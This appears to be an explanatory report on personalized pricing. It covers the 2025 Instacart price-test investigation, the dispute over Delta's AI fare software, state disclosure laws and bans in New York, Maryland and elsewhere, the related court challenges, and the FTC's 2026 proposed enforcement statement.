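Instacart takes grocery orders for many retail chains, and its workers collect the goods from the shops. In 2022 it bought Eversight, whose software runs price tests. The product-testing organization Consumer Reports, the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, and the journalism organization More Perfect Union investigated whether Instacart's customers were seeing different prices. They published their results on 9 December 2025.

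Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes five tests in September 2025 with 437 volunteers. Each test covered one store, either a Safeway or a Target. Four groups of volunteers met by video call, and a fifth met in a conference room in Washington. In each test, the volunteers opened Instacart at the same time, selected the store and put the same 18 to 20 items in their carts. They took screenshots of the prices and bought nothing. After removing incomplete and mistaken entries, such as those with the wrong size of cereal box, the investigators had 193 usable entries.

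Prices differed between shoppers for 74% of the items. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gaps were 23%. At one Safeway in Washington, a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Basket totals varied less, by about 7% on average, because few shoppers got the highest or lowest price on every item. In Seattle, the totals ranged from $114.34 to $123.93.

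The shoppers fell into groups whose members saw the same price for every item. At a Target in Saint Paul, Minnesota, nearly everyone belonged to one of seven groups. About a quarter of the shoppers saw the lowest total, $81.24, and 5% saw the highest, $86.78.

Instacart estimates that a household of four spends $17,424 a year on groceries. The investigators applied the 7% gap to this amount and got a possible difference of about $1,200 a year. Instacart called the figure "completely wrong." It is at least easy to misread, because it compares a family in the most expensive group on every order with one always in the cheapest. At the Target in North Canton, Ohio, nearly 63% of shoppers saw one of the two lowest totals, and the average total was about 2% above the lowest. If every order had that spread, a family assigned to a random group each time would pay roughly $350 a year more than one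 that always got the lowest prices.

The screenshots do not show what Instacart would have charged without the tests, so it is unclear whether the tests cost shoppers money overall. The company said it showed some customers slightly more than the earlier price and others slightly less. In Seattle, 62% of the shoppers saw a box of Wheat Thins at $4.89, the highest price, while 8% saw it at $3.99. The test gave 38% of them a discount if the normal price was $4.89, but raised the price for 92% if it was $3.99.

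The same uncertainty affects a later comparison by two of the investigators. *Same Cart Different Price*, a slide presentation (Gardner and Gedye, 2026), contrasts Instacart's statement that most customers see the standard price with a finding that 92% of shoppers "paid more than lowest price." Both statements can be true, because the standard price need not be the lowest. The 92% figure comes from the Seattle store alone, and none of the shoppers there bought anything.

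### Random tests or personal data

The investigators looked for signs that Instacart had based prices on who the shoppers were. They asked the volunteers about their age, race, gender and income, and asked those in the Target tests how often they used Instacart. They compared each group's average prices and ran regressions, which estimate how each trait relates to price when the others are held constant. The differences between groups were small and not statistically meaningful. Shoppers sitting together in the conference room also saw different prices, so distance from the store was not the reason.

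These results fit Instacart's account that it assigned customers to groups at random, by product category and store location, and used no personal or demographic data. They do not rule out a small effect. If totals at every store varied as much as in North Canton, comparing two equal halves of the 193 shoppers would usually detect a difference of 1% but would often miss a smaller one. The survey also left out much that a company could know about its customers, such as how each had responded to earlier price changes.

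Gardner and Gedye point to patents held by Instacart and Eversight that mention purchase history, age, gender, household size and income. Instacart told the investigators that the patents used broad language to keep its options open. Companies often patent methods they never use, so the patents are evidence of what Instacart considered possible, not of how it set prices. The investigation showed that Instacart ran price tests on a large share of the items in these baskets, but it did not show that Instacart personalized prices.

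Instacart did acknowledge one use of personal data, telling the investigators that brands that advertise on its platform "may use behavioral data" to decide on discounts and promotional offers.

The screenshots also showed a practice that could be deceptive even if it used no personal data. All the shoppers at one Washington Safeway saw ketchup on sale for $4.99, but the crossed-out original price was $5.29 for some and $5.34, $5.39 or $5.59 for others. Groundwork Collaborative suggested that this might conflict with FTC guidance against fictitious original prices, which mislead buyers about how much they are saving.

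Instacart said that retailers controlled their own prices and that only ten of them ran tests. Target, however, told the investigators that it had no business relationship with Instacart and did not dictate the prices there. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added its own charge, and had been testing how large that charge should be.

### Instacart changes its policy

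Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* lists letters that at least 12 members of Congress sent in response within two weeks. On 17 December, Reuters reported that the FTC was investigating Instacart's pricing tool. The FTC would not confirm this, but said it was "disturbed" by what it had read in the press. In January 2026, New York's attorney general sent Instacart her own questions under a state disclosure law.

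On 22 December Instacart ended all item price tests, including those that retailers ran with Eversight. It maintained that the tests had never used personal data, but conceded that it had fallen short of some customers' expectations. Two families shopping for the same items from the same store at the same time would now see the same prices.

This promise does not cover discounts. Instacart told Consumer Reports that retailers and brands could keep testing promotions. In pricing principles published in 2026, it promised never to use personal information to set item prices, membership prices or fees, but said it would keep offering personalized coupons, which it called "fundamentally different from surveillance pricing." For shoppers, the difference can be slight, since a coupon sent only to Ben leaves him and Ana paying what they would have paid under separate prices.

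During this controversy, on 18 December, the FTC announced that Instacart would pay $60 million in refunds. The settlement did not concern the price tests. According to the FTC, Instacart had advertised free delivery on first orders while charging a mandatory service fee of up to 15% of the order. It had also promised "100% satisfaction" but typically gave unhappy customers a small credit toward a later order, and hid the option of a refund. The FTC also said Instacart had not clearly told people who signed up for a free trial of its subscription service, Instacart+, that they would have to pay when the trial ended. Claims Journal (2025) reported that Instacart "flatly" denied wrongdoing. These are familiar kinds of deception claims, and they do not indicate how the agency would treat a personalized price.

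### The dispute over Delta's fares

Airlines have changed their fares with demand for decades. The dispute over Delta was about whether new software would let it also use data about individual passengers to set fares.

In November 2024 Delta's president, Glen Hauenstein, told investors that the airline was undertaking a "full reengineering of how we price" with Fetcherr, an Israeli company that makes AI pricing software. He described the goal as a price "available on that flight, on that time, to you, the individual," according to Fortune's *Delta moves toward eliminating set prices in favor of AI* (2025). AirlineGeeks' *Delta Expanding Use of AI to Set Ticket Prices* reports that Hauenstein said on a 10 July 2025 earnings call that the system covered about 3% of Delta's domestic business and that Delta aimed for 20% by the end of the year. He also said the system was still in a test phase,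 as Constellation Research's *Delta starting to scale its AI-driven dynamic pricing system* (2025) noted.

Eleven days later, Senators Ruben Gallego, Richard Blumenthal and Mark Warner told Delta's chief executive in a letter (U.S. Senate, 2025) that they feared fares would rise to each passenger's "pain point." They quoted Fetcherr's chief executive, who had said that his company trained its technology on "all the data we can get our hands on." They asked which data Delta used and which it had decided not to use. They also asked how many passengers a day saw fares from the system, which routes it would cover, and whether the 20% referred to fares, routes or something else. Finally, they asked whether the rollout differed between Delta's app and a web browser in private mode, which could matter if the system recognized individual customers.

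Delta (2025) replied on 31 July that the senators had misunderstood. It said it had never used, was not testing and did not plan any fare product that "targets customers with individualized prices based on personal data." According to Delta, Fetcherr's software combined purchasing data for each route and flight, forecast demand and recommended fares, which could go up or down. Delta said that its analysts oversaw the recommendations and that Fetcherr received no personal information. It added that it filed its fares publicly several times a day and that anyone could compare them without logging in.

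If this account is accurate, Delta's fares are dynamic but not personalized. The account is hard to reconcile with what Hauenstein told investors. He was describing a future system, but Delta's denial covered its plans as well as its current practice. He may have been speaking loosely about a fare calculated at the moment of each search. Airlines file fares publicly and customers can search anonymously, which makes it harder to charge individual fares in secret, though an airline could still send a private discount to a customer it recognizes.

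Delta did not provide the number of passengers, the list of routes or the meaning of the 20% figure. In a U.S. House of Representatives letter (2025) of 5 November, 24 members complained that Delta had answered none of the senators' substantive questions. This was too harsh, since Delta had answered the central one about personal data. But the members also asked a useful new question: how Delta defined "personal data," and whether it used any data at all to set individualized prices. A company might not count a phone model or a ZIP code as personal, although either can help predict what someone will pay.

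Travel Weekly's *Delta responds to AI pricing controversy* quotes American Airlines' chief executive, Robert Isom, who said that it was not appropriate to talk about using AI to trick customers and that American would not do it. Neither Delta nor its critics produced a comparison of the fares that different people saw for the same seat at the same moment, which would have tested Delta's account.

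### How common personalized pricing is

At the end of 2025, nobody had a reliable count of the sellers that personalize prices. The figure of 250 clients is not one, because it comes from only six vendors. The FTC chose them because they advertised targeted pricing, and their clients include companies that sell to other businesses and users of tools that only rank products or set prices for whole stores.

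The evidence is clearest for personalized discounts. Instacart says it uses data to offer some customers lower prices, and Groundwork Collaborative cites an earlier Consumer Reports investigation of personalized coupons at the supermarket chain Kroger. Evidence that sellers use personal data to show one shopper a higher listed price than another is much weaker. The FTC staff gave hypothetical examples, the Instacart investigation found what look like random tests, and Delta denied the practice.

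Some public claims about prevalence go beyond this evidence. The House members told Delta that there were "numerous examples in other industries" of companies using generative AI for surveillance pricing. Their source was the FTC's January 2025 announcement, whose examples were all hypothetical.

The lack of confirmed cases is also only weak evidence that the practice is rare. The Instacart investigation needed hundreds of volunteers to compare prices at five stores, and the investigators still could not see how the company had assigned people to groups. Such a comparison would also miss the method Shiller describes, in which the price changes for everyone at once.

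However, sellers may hold back from personalizing prices. Instacart ended even its random price tests within two weeks of bad publicity, and ZipRecruiter's managers capped their prices because they feared annoying customers. A company that falsely and publicly denies using personal data also takes a legal risk, since the FTC presumes that express claims are material.

The sellers' records could settle much of this, because they would show what each customer saw and which data went into the price. For its 2024 study, the FTC ordered only the vendors to provide information, and it did not send such orders to sellers until October 2026.

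## 2025 and 2026: state laws that require a notice or ban the practice

States began to regulate sellers while the FTC was still studying vendors. In May 2025 New York passed a law requiring sellers to tell shoppers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey passed laws in 2026 that restrict personalized pricing itself. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026) counts more than 100 state and federal bills on the subject introduced that year.

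### New York's one-sentence notice

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act covers any person or business that sells to consumers and is based in the state or does business there. If the seller uses an algorithm and a shopper's personal data to set that shopper's price, it must display this sentence on or near the price: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." The seller can choose the font and format, as long as an average consumer can easily see and understand the notice.

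New York State's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 349-A* defines "algorithm" and "personal data" broadly. An algorithm is any automated computation that follows a set of rules, and personal data is anything that "could reasonably be linked, directly or indirectly, with a specific consumer or device." The notice requirement can apply even if the seller isn't estimating what the shopper would pay. A grocery chain might therefore have to give the notice for an ordinary loyalty price, such as milk at $3.70 for anyone with a card, if its app applies that price automatically when a cardholder logs in.

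Insurers and many financial institutions are exempt. Sellers also don't need to give a notice when they offer existing subscribers less than their contract price. Taxi and ride-hailing companies can use a passenger's location without a notice if they use it only to calculate the fare from the trip's distance and duration.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. She must first send the seller a letter that identifies the violation and sets a deadline for fixing it. If the seller misses the deadline, she can ask a court for an injunction without proving that anyone was harmed, and the court can add a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation. The law does not define a single violation. If a court counted each price shown without a notice as a violation, a seller that showed 5,000 such prices could owe up to $5 million.

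New York's algorithmic pricing disclosure law officially took effect on 8 July 2025, but the state agreed not to enforce it while a court considered a challenge. Enforcement began on 10 November. Attorney General Letitia James asked New Yorkers to report companies that fail to disclose algorithmic pricing, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Law Requiring Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Goes Into Effect* (2025), but shoppers can rarely tell when a notice is missing.

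The law firm Proskauer, in *Your Data, Your Price*, mentions food delivery apps as a place where people may have seen the notice. A seller that posts it publicly admits that personal data affects its prices, which few companies had done before. But a cautious company may post the notice more widely than it needs to. The notice also leaves out which data the seller used and whether the shopper is paying more or less than other people.

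In January 2026 James sent Instacart questions about its pricing under this law. The law could require a notice for Instacart's price tests even if they were random, as the company said. Instacart may have stored each shopper's test group with their account so that they kept seeing the same prices, and a court could treat that record as data linked to a specific consumer.

### The retailers' First Amendment case

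The National Retail Federation, a trade association, sued James on 2 July 2025. It argued that the notice forces retailers to make a misleading statement about their own prices. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them, but courts protect commercial speech less than other speech.

A law that restricts commercial speech must pass intermediate scrutiny, which means it must directly advance a substantial government interest without restricting more speech than necessary. Courts are more lenient toward a law that only makes sellers disclose facts about their own goods or services, under a test the Supreme Court set out in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). The required statement must be "purely factual and uncontroversial," and the requirement must be reasonably related to the state's interest in preventing deception and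 not be unjustified or unduly burdensome. The federal appeals court that covers New York has interpreted that interest broadly and applied the test to laws that simply give customers better information.

On 8 October 2025 Judge Jed Rakoff, of the federal district court in Manhattan, applied the *Zauderer* test and dismissed the case. He found the notice plainly factual, because a seller has to display it only when it is true. His opinion appears in the appendix to the National Retail Federation's *Brief and Special Appendix for Plaintiff-Appellant* (2026).

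The retailers argued that a true sentence can still mislead. If a shop offered a discount on shoes to customers who had left them in their online carts, it would have to print the notice beside the discount, and customers might conclude that it had raised the price or looked into their income or health. The federation relied on a 2023 ruling in which another appeals court objected to a warning that a chemical was "known" to cause cancer, because ordinary readers would not have understood the special legal meaning of "known." Rakoff replied that the federation had not identified any word in New York's notice with a similar problem. He considered the retailers' fears about shoppers' reactions speculative.

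Rakoff also rejected the argument that the notice was controversial. A retailer can display the sentence without taking a side in the debate over pricing algorithms, and it remains free to tell customers that such pricing is good for them. The appeals court had recently applied the same lenient test to a law that makes employers tell workers about their reproductive health rights, a topic at least as divisive. The federation complained that the notice would take up valuable space on product pages and in search results, but Rakoff did not think one sentence on a web page was an undue burden.

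Finally, the federation called the law a response to a hypothetical problem, noting that the FTC staff had described their January 2025 findings as initial. Rakoff answered that the staff had examined real tools that could produce individual prices, and that the federation itself said its members offered different prices to different customers. New York did not need data to justify a factual disclosure, so his ruling does not establish that personalized pricing is common or harmful.

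Both sides have overstated their evidence. The National Retail Federation cites one study of airline fares and another of restaurant delivery to show that algorithmic pricing benefits consumers. Both studies are about dynamic pricing, so they don't show whether prices based on personal data have the same effect. The New York Attorney General's *Brief for Appellee* (2026) states that Mac users were charged more for hotel rooms than PC users, but Orbitz, the company in question, denied offering the same room at different prices. The state's other prominent example is more relevant. It is a 2019 news report about Target shoppers who saw prices rise when they browsed online inside a Target store.

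The federation appealed on 31 October 2025 to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. It argues that Rakoff should have let the parties gather evidence before he chose a test, that he should have applied intermediate scrutiny, and that he should at least have let it amend its complaint. The state answers that a judge can choose the test from the text of the law, and that the notice would survive intermediate scrutiny too. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, supports the retailers. The Chamber predicts that many businesses will give up algorithmic pricing, including discounts, rather than disparage their own offers, according to MediaPost's *Chamber Of Commerce Blasts NY Algorithmic Pricing Law*. The Chamber's page on the case, *National Retail Federation v. James* (2025), lists the appeal as pending.

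In August 2026 the Second Circuit struck down a different disclosure law. New York City had required DoorDash, Grubhub and Uber Eats to give restaurants the names, addresses, email addresses and phone numbers of customers who ordered from them. According to Reuters' *NYC law on sharing food delivery apps’ data unconstitutional* (2026), the three judges objected that the apps had to disclose information about their customers, not simply about their own services. The decision probably does little to help the retailers, because the state's pricing notice concerns the seller's own price and only the customer whose data the seller used needs to see it.

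### Maryland's ban on higher grocery prices

Maryland was the first state to prohibit some personalized prices. Governor Wes Moore signed the Protection From Predatory Pricing Act on 28 April 2026, and it took effect on 1 October. According to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026), the ban covers food that is exempt from the state's sales tax, which generally means groceries rather than meals for immediate consumption. The law applies to food retailers with premises of at least 15,000 square feet and to services that deliver such food for others.

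The law bars the sellers it covers from using personal data to set a higher price for a consumer. Personal data includes any information that someone could reasonably link to an identifiable person, but not public information or data stripped of identifying details.

Maryland's law confusingly calls the banned practice "dynamic pricing." The term may be left over from an earlier draft, since the text of the General Assembly's *House Bill 895* includes a definition, later replaced, that covered price changes within one business day based on demand. Under the final law, a supermarket can still raise the price of milk for everyone before a snowstorm.

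The law has nine exceptions. Two allow sellers to correct pricing errors and reset prices after a system outage, and three allow prices to reflect costs or local supply and demand. The remaining four leave considerable room for personalized pricing:

- promotions, loyalty benefits and other temporary discounts, including price changes meant to retain existing customers
- prices offered through a loyalty or membership program that any consumer can join
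- prices connected with a subscription
- prices offered to people who agree to provide personal data in exchange

Consumer Reports criticized the law because it bans higher prices without defining a standard price to compare them with. A chain could therefore post a high price for everyone and use personal data to choose who gets a coupon. The organization also said the loyalty exception applies even if members pay more than other shoppers. It said the Maryland Retail Alliance strongly opposed the bill until legislators added several exemptions.

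Kroger sent one customer a profile 62 pages long after the customer used a state privacy law to ask for it. Consumer Reports found that Kroger's profiles included guesses about income, education and family size. Maryland's exceptions allow a supermarket chain to use such information to choose its discounts.

A separate provision prohibits these sellers from using data about legally protected traits to deny a customer an advantage that others receive. It covers all the consumer goods and services they sell, not only groceries.

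Under Maryland's law, the attorney general must notify a seller of a violation and give it 45 days to fix the problem, and cannot bring a case if it does. A seller could therefore charge illegal prices until it received a notice, then stop and owe nothing. A seller that continues faces fines of up to $10,000 per violation, or up to $25,000 for a repeat violation. Shoppers cannot sue under this law, although they can sue over other violations of Maryland's main consumer protection statute.

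Enforcement also requires people who understand pricing software. The attorney general's office estimated that it would need another lawyer and a technologist, at about $325,000 a year. The state's legislative analysts accepted that the work required specialized knowledge but were unsure there would be enough complaints to justify new staff.

### Broader bans and bills in other states

New Jersey followed on 23 July 2026, when Governor Mikie Sherrill signed the Fair Price Protection Act. Inside Privacy's *Surveillance Pricing* (2026) describes the act as prohibiting charging consumers different prices for groceries because of their personal data. MultiState's *State Surveillance Pricing Laws Spread as Maryland Leads the Way* reports that bills covering all retailers had passed both chambers in Connecticut and Colorado. Connecticut's bill became law, but Colorado is not on the Future of Privacy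 Forum's later list of states with broad laws on the subject.

Lawyers count the enacted laws differently. Kelley Drye's *Surveillance Pricing Under the Microscope* (2026) adds Vermont to a list of New York, Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey. JD Supra's *The Price of Dynamic and Personalized Pricing* mentions a Tennessee law on personalized algorithmic pricing that took effect on 1 July 2026.

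California's bill, AB 2564, was not yet among these laws when the law firm Greenberg Traurig compared state laws in September 2026. The firm's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* lists California among the states that restrict pricing tools that use competitors' data, but not among those that regulate prices based on a consumer's own data. Restrictions on the use of competitors' data address a different problem. Rival sellers that share a pricing tool may end up charging everyone the same high price, which is an antitrust concern even if the tool contains no information about shoppers.

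New York may soon replace its notice requirement with a ban. On 4 June 2026 its legislature passed the One Fair Price Act, which would prohibit businesses from using data such as purchase history, real-time location, income or inferred household size to set individual prices. Wilson Sonsini's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026) explains that sellers could still use dynamic pricing algorithms that do not set prices from personal data, with a modified notice. The ban would not apply to genuine discounts, according to Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* (2026), so its effect could depend heavily on which discounts count as genuine.

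Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December 2026 to act on the bill. Legislators removed a provision that would have let consumers sue. In *NY’s Surveillance Pricing Bill Is a Step in the Right Direction* (2026), the American Economic Liberties Project urges Hochul to restore the provision and reject exemptions for particular industries.

| Law | What it does | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
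| New York, Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act | Requires a notice beside the price | Most consumer goods and services | Enforceable since 10 November 2025 |
| Maryland, Protection From Predatory Pricing Act | Bans higher prices based on personal data, with nine exceptions | Groceries from large food retailers and delivery services | In force since 1 October 2026 |
| Connecticut's 2026 law | Restricts individual prices based on personal data | Retailers in general | Enacted |
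| New Jersey, Fair Price Protection Act | Bans different prices based on personal data | Groceries | Signed on 23 July 2026 |
| New York, One Fair Price Act | Would ban individual prices based on personal data, except genuine discounts | Consumer goods and services | Passed on 4 June 2026; governor's deadline is 31 December |

A ban may be harder to defend under the First Amendment than a notice. On 29 September 2026, in a case brought by the software company RealPage, Judge Valerie Caproni, who sits on the same court as Rakoff, temporarily blocked the part of a New York law that prohibited landlords from setting rents on the recommendation of software that performs a "coordinating function." She held that the software's recommendations were commercial speech and that this part of the law would probably fail intermediate scrutiny, though she said it was a close call.

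Many other pricing tools also recommend prices to sellers. Devlin (2026), in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*, argues that Caproni's reasoning could therefore threaten the One Fair Price Act. But intermediate scrutiny depends on how well a law fits its purpose, and the rent law was meant to stop landlords from coordinating, not to stop sellers from using data about individual buyers. A court could accept that pricing recommendations are speech and still uphold a ban on personalized prices.

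### The same carton of milk under three sets of rules

Suppose a large grocery chain normally charges $4 for a carton of milk. Its delivery app charges Ana $4.50 because an algorithm has inferred from her purchases that she has several children.

New York's notice law allows this price if the chain displays the required sentence beside it. The chain does not have to tell Ana that most customers pay $4, or that her children affected the price. If the chain uses Ben's data to offer him a price of $3.50, he gets the same notice.

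In Maryland, the chain may not charge Ana the extra 50 cents, even with a notice, unless an exception applies. It could instead raise the posted price to $4.50 and send 50-cent coupons to customers whose data suggest they would otherwise buy less milk. Ana would again pay $4.50, while those customers would pay $4. In New York, the chain would probably have to put the notice on the coupons if an algorithm used personal data to choose who received them.

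Under the FTC's proposed statement, if shoppers expect everyone to pay the same price for milk, the chain is likely to break Section 5 unless it discloses that the price is personalized, the basis for it and the types of data used. The sentence New York requires mentions an algorithm and personal data but does not explain the basis or list the types of data, so the chain could comply with New York's law and still fall short of the FTC's standard. Even if it made every disclosure the FTC wants, it could still break Maryland's law.

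### Congress and the limits of federal policy

Members of Congress have proposed national bans. Bershteyn, Lent and colleagues (2026), in *Maryland Becomes the First State to Restrict Surveillance Pricing*, list three bills that were in committee in May 2026:

- The Stop Price Gouging in Grocery Stores Act would prohibit food stores from adjusting prices based on personal information, including through electronic shelf labels.
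- The Stop AI Price Gouging and Wage Fixing Act, which Representative Greg Casar introduced, would apply to goods and services generally. It would ban automated systems from using personal information, genetic information, behavior or biometrics to customize prices.
- The One Fair Price Act of 2025, from Senator Ruben Gallego and three other Democrats, would prohibit using surveillance data to charge consumers different prices for the same or a very similar product.

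The Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on surveillance pricing on 4 August 2026, two weeks before the FTC published its proposal.

The FTC's proposed statement does not mention displacing state law, and it could not do so on its own because it does not bind the public. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. That effort could eventually affect the state pricing statutes, because the order was about AI laws in general and pricing algorithms often use machine learning.

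States also have their own general laws against unfair or deceptive practices. Holland & Knight (2026) notes that state enforcers are developing theories for applying these laws to personalized pricing. A seller could therefore face a state lawsuit over a personalized price even in a state with no notice requirement or ban.

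## August 2026: what the proposed statement says

The statement the FTC proposed on 19 August 2026 is eight pages long, including footnotes. It describes when buyers should learn that a price is personalized and what they should learn about it. Unlike New York, the FTC does not give sellers a sentence to display, and unlike Maryland, it does not prohibit any prices outright. Lawyers who have analyzed the text disagree most about discounts, which the FTC hardly mentions.

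### From hidden fees to personalized prices

The FTC presents the proposal as a continuation of its work on hidden fees, which aims to make sure people pay the price they see. A footnote lists the earlier steps. In May 2025 a rule against misleading fees took effect for live-event tickets and short-term lodging, such as hotels. That December the apartment company Greystar agreed to pay $24 million over how it advertised rents, and Instacart agreed to the $60 million in refunds. In April 2026 the FTC announced that the ticket marketplace StubHub was refunding $10 million in fees. It also announced full refunds from the car dealer Lindsay Auto Group over deceptive prices and unwanted extras.

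An undisclosed personalized price is a different problem from a hidden fee. If a delivery app advertises milk at $4 and adds a $2 service fee at checkout, the advertised price is incomplete. If the app shows Ana a price of $4.50 because of her data and then charges her $4.50, she pays the price she saw. She may be mistaken only about what other people pay. The fee cases show that the agency cares about misleading prices, but they do not settle whether it could win a case over an undisclosed personalized price.

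In March 2026 the FTC asked the public about a possible rule on rental housing fees, and on 14 April it asked about one for food and grocery delivery platforms. Despite its title, the second request, *Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees in Online Food Delivery Services* (2026), is an advance notice, which the agency publishes before drafting a rule. Most of its 65 questions concern fees, but in one the FTC asked how far platforms vary prices using data such as location, purchase history or the customer's device. It also asked whether those prices were higher or lower than others, whether platforms disclosed them, whether customers could opt out, and whether a rule should require disclosure. Unlike a policy statement, a rule would let the FTC seek civil penalties and obtain refunds more easily.

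The next day, Ferguson told a Senate committee that the FTC would focus on hidden fees and misleading prices, according to LexBlog (2026). In a note on his testimony, *FTC Oversight Hearing* (2026), the law firm Kelley Drye told companies to watch for an FTC policy statement on disclosing personalized prices. The proposal appeared four months later.

### The vote and the comment period

The Commission approved the request for comments 2–0, according to the FTC. Five commissioners had voted on the study of pricing vendors in 2024. The proposal's docket number is FTC-2026-1057, and the original deadline for public comments was 18 September.

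On 27 August several retail trade associations, including NACS (2026), which represents convenience stores and fuel retailers, asked for another 60 days to comment, until 17 November. On 3 September the FTC extended the deadline by seven days, to 25 September. In May it had refused to extend the 30-day comment period on food delivery fees. The FTC's *Food Delivery Fees ANPRM Statement* (2026) explains that it had already collected comments on many of those practices and would ask for more if it proposed a rule.

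BCLP's *Second Sweep* (2026) notes that this was the FTC's second proposed enforcement policy statement in two months, and that asking for comments on such statements broke from past practice. The firm also points out that the proposal does not use the results of the agency's own study of pricing vendors. The FTC cites Ferguson's 2024 statement about that study, but none of the staff's findings about what the tools can do. It writes instead that the extent of personalized pricing "is not well understood."

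### When a seller should disclose

The FTC expects a disclosure where consumers reasonably believe that a price "will not vary based on their personal data." For example, it says that shoppers in a store expect the shelf price to be the same for everyone there at that moment, and that visitors to a retailer's product page online expect others to see the same price. The principle applies to every industry, whereas Maryland and New Jersey wrote their laws for groceries.

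The FTC cites no survey or other evidence for these two expectations. BCLP doubts these are easy to measure, because stores have long offered discounts and loyalty benefits that appear only at checkout. The FTC does cite a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which 67% of Americans said they understood little or nothing about what companies do with their data, but that finding does not show what people expect of prices.

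The proposal also describes price differences that buyers do expect. Prices can change with supply and demand, and can differ between regions because of taxes, regulations and market conditions. In these cases, everyone in the same market faces the same conditions. Insurance and credit prices depend on the individual, but the FTC accepts this because insurers and lenders have to take each customer's risk into account.

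Even those industries have to explain some of their prices. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a company that charges someone more because of a credit report must tell them, and they can get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors. Many states have similar requirements for insurers. The FTC cites these laws to support its approach, which would extend similar explanations to goods such as milk.

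A seller cannot assume its whole industry is exempt just because some of its prices vary. Baker McKenzie's *FTC Proposes Enforcement Framework for Personalized Pricing* (2026) lists surge pricing for rides, along with insurance and credit, as an area the FTC treats differently. But two of the FTC's seven examples of questionable pricing involve ride-hailing companies. Passengers may expect to pay more when it rains, but not because of what is on their phones. The FTC does not mention airlines, so it is unclear what it thinks airline passengers expect.

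The FTC also never mentions artificial intelligence or algorithms. Morgan Lewis' *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy on Personalized Pricing, Seeks Public Comment* (2026) observes that the proposal's coverage depends on whether a seller used personal data to personalize a price, regardless of the method. Suppose a hotel clerk reads in a guest's email that she is coming for a funeral and adds $40 to her rate by hand. The proposal would cover that price. New York's notice law probably would not, because no algorithm set it. If the hotel used an AI system to set one rate for all guests based on occupancy and the weather, the proposal would not apply.

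Much therefore depends on what counts as personal data, which the FTC does not define. Alston & Bird (2026) warns that the term could include information that customers already know a company has, such as their past transactions. The FTC's example of a good disclosure supports this reading, because it concerns a price based on past purchases.

### What the disclosure should contain

The seller should tell customers clearly and conspicuously that it has personalized the price, on what basis it did so, and which kinds of data it used. The FTC introduces these items with "such as," so a seller may need to add other relevant information. Arnold & Porter's *All Eyes on Personalized Pricing* (2026) advises companies to put the disclosure where customers see the price, not behind a link.

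The FTC gives an example of an inadequate disclosure in which a seller tells a customer only that the price was "specially selected." This would probably mislead the customer because it leaves out how the seller chose the price. Many shoppers would think they were being done a favor. The phrase comes from a 1937 Supreme Court case about a publisher that falsely told people it had specially selected them to receive free books.

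In the adequate example, the seller explains that it based the price on an estimate of what the customer is willing to pay, drawn from the customer's earlier purchases from the same retailer through the same login account. The FTC considers this explanation likely to be enough if it is accurate and complete.

Suppose Ana reads such a disclosure beside her $4.50 milk. She no longer assumes everyone pays $4.50, and she has a reason to check the price elsewhere or without logging in. If her brother has been buying expensive food through her account, she can see why the estimate might be wrong. She can also keep future purchases out of the data by shopping without the account. The FTC considers the disclosure sufficient because it gives customers this kind of information and alerts them that it may be worth acting on.

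Ana cannot tell from the FTC's example whether she is paying more or less than other customers, but she could from Connecticut's required notice. InfoLawGroup's *The Price Is Right, Just Not the Same for Everyone* (2026) quotes the notice as "THIS PRICE WAS INCREASED USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA," and Arnold & Porter quotes a longer version that also contains the word "increased." A seller that follows the FTC's proposal is still barred from misleading buyers about the effect of personalization. The FTC describes a customer who believes a price is a discount earned through past purchases, when the seller has raised it because of data on the customer's disposable income or shopping at other firms.

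A price based on one retailer's purchase records is also the easiest kind to explain. ZipRecruiter's experimental prices used 133 variables, and a large retailer might combine purchases with location, browsing and data from brokers. InfoLawGroup expects companies to struggle to describe these inputs clearly at the point of sale without alarming customers, especially if they differ from product to product.

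It is also unclear how specific the "basis" must be. If a grocery chain infers from Ana's purchases that she has children, it could describe the basis as her estimated willingness to pay or say that it charges more to households with children. The first description resembles the example the FTC considers adequate. The second would tell Ana much more about why she is paying $4.50, and a court might find the disclosure incomplete without it.

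The FTC separately warns that a business may violate Section 5 if it collects, uses or shares personal data for personalized pricing without adequate disclosure or without consent. A business may also violate Section 5 if it does not sufficiently verify that consumers agreed to the collection of their data for that purpose. The FTC cites earlier cases over televisions that recorded what people watched and rented computers that monitored their users. Baker McKenzie concludes that a seller may not be able to rely on a data supplier's contractual assurance that people consented. The FTC does not limit this warning to markets where buyers expect a uniform price, so it might apply even where customers know that prices are personalized.

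### Seven scenarios

Near the end of the proposal, the FTC lists seven scenarios in which a personalized price without adequate disclosure would raise concerns under Section 5. In four of them the data reveal a pressing need, in two a lack of alternatives, and in one the customer's location:

| What the data reveal | Seller | Why the customer pays more |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Grocery chain | Several children live in the home of a customer who orders milk |
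| Need | Hotel | The guest is probably traveling for a funeral or other personal business that cannot be missed |
| Need | Ride-hailing company | A passenger going to a medical facility seems to have a life-threatening emergency or condition |
| Need | Retailer of home-security cameras | Court filings indicate that the customer was recently the victim of a crime |
| Lack of alternatives | Food delivery company | The customer is unable or unlikely to go out for food |
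| Lack of alternatives | Ride-hailing company | The customer has not installed any competitor's app |
| Location | Retailer with a website | The customer is browsing the site from inside the retailer's store or parking lot |

The groups overlap. A customer in the parking lot has already made the trip and may be less willing to go elsewhere, so location can also indicate a lack of alternatives. This scenario resembles the one in the 2019 news report about Target that New York's attorney general cited when defending the state's notice law.

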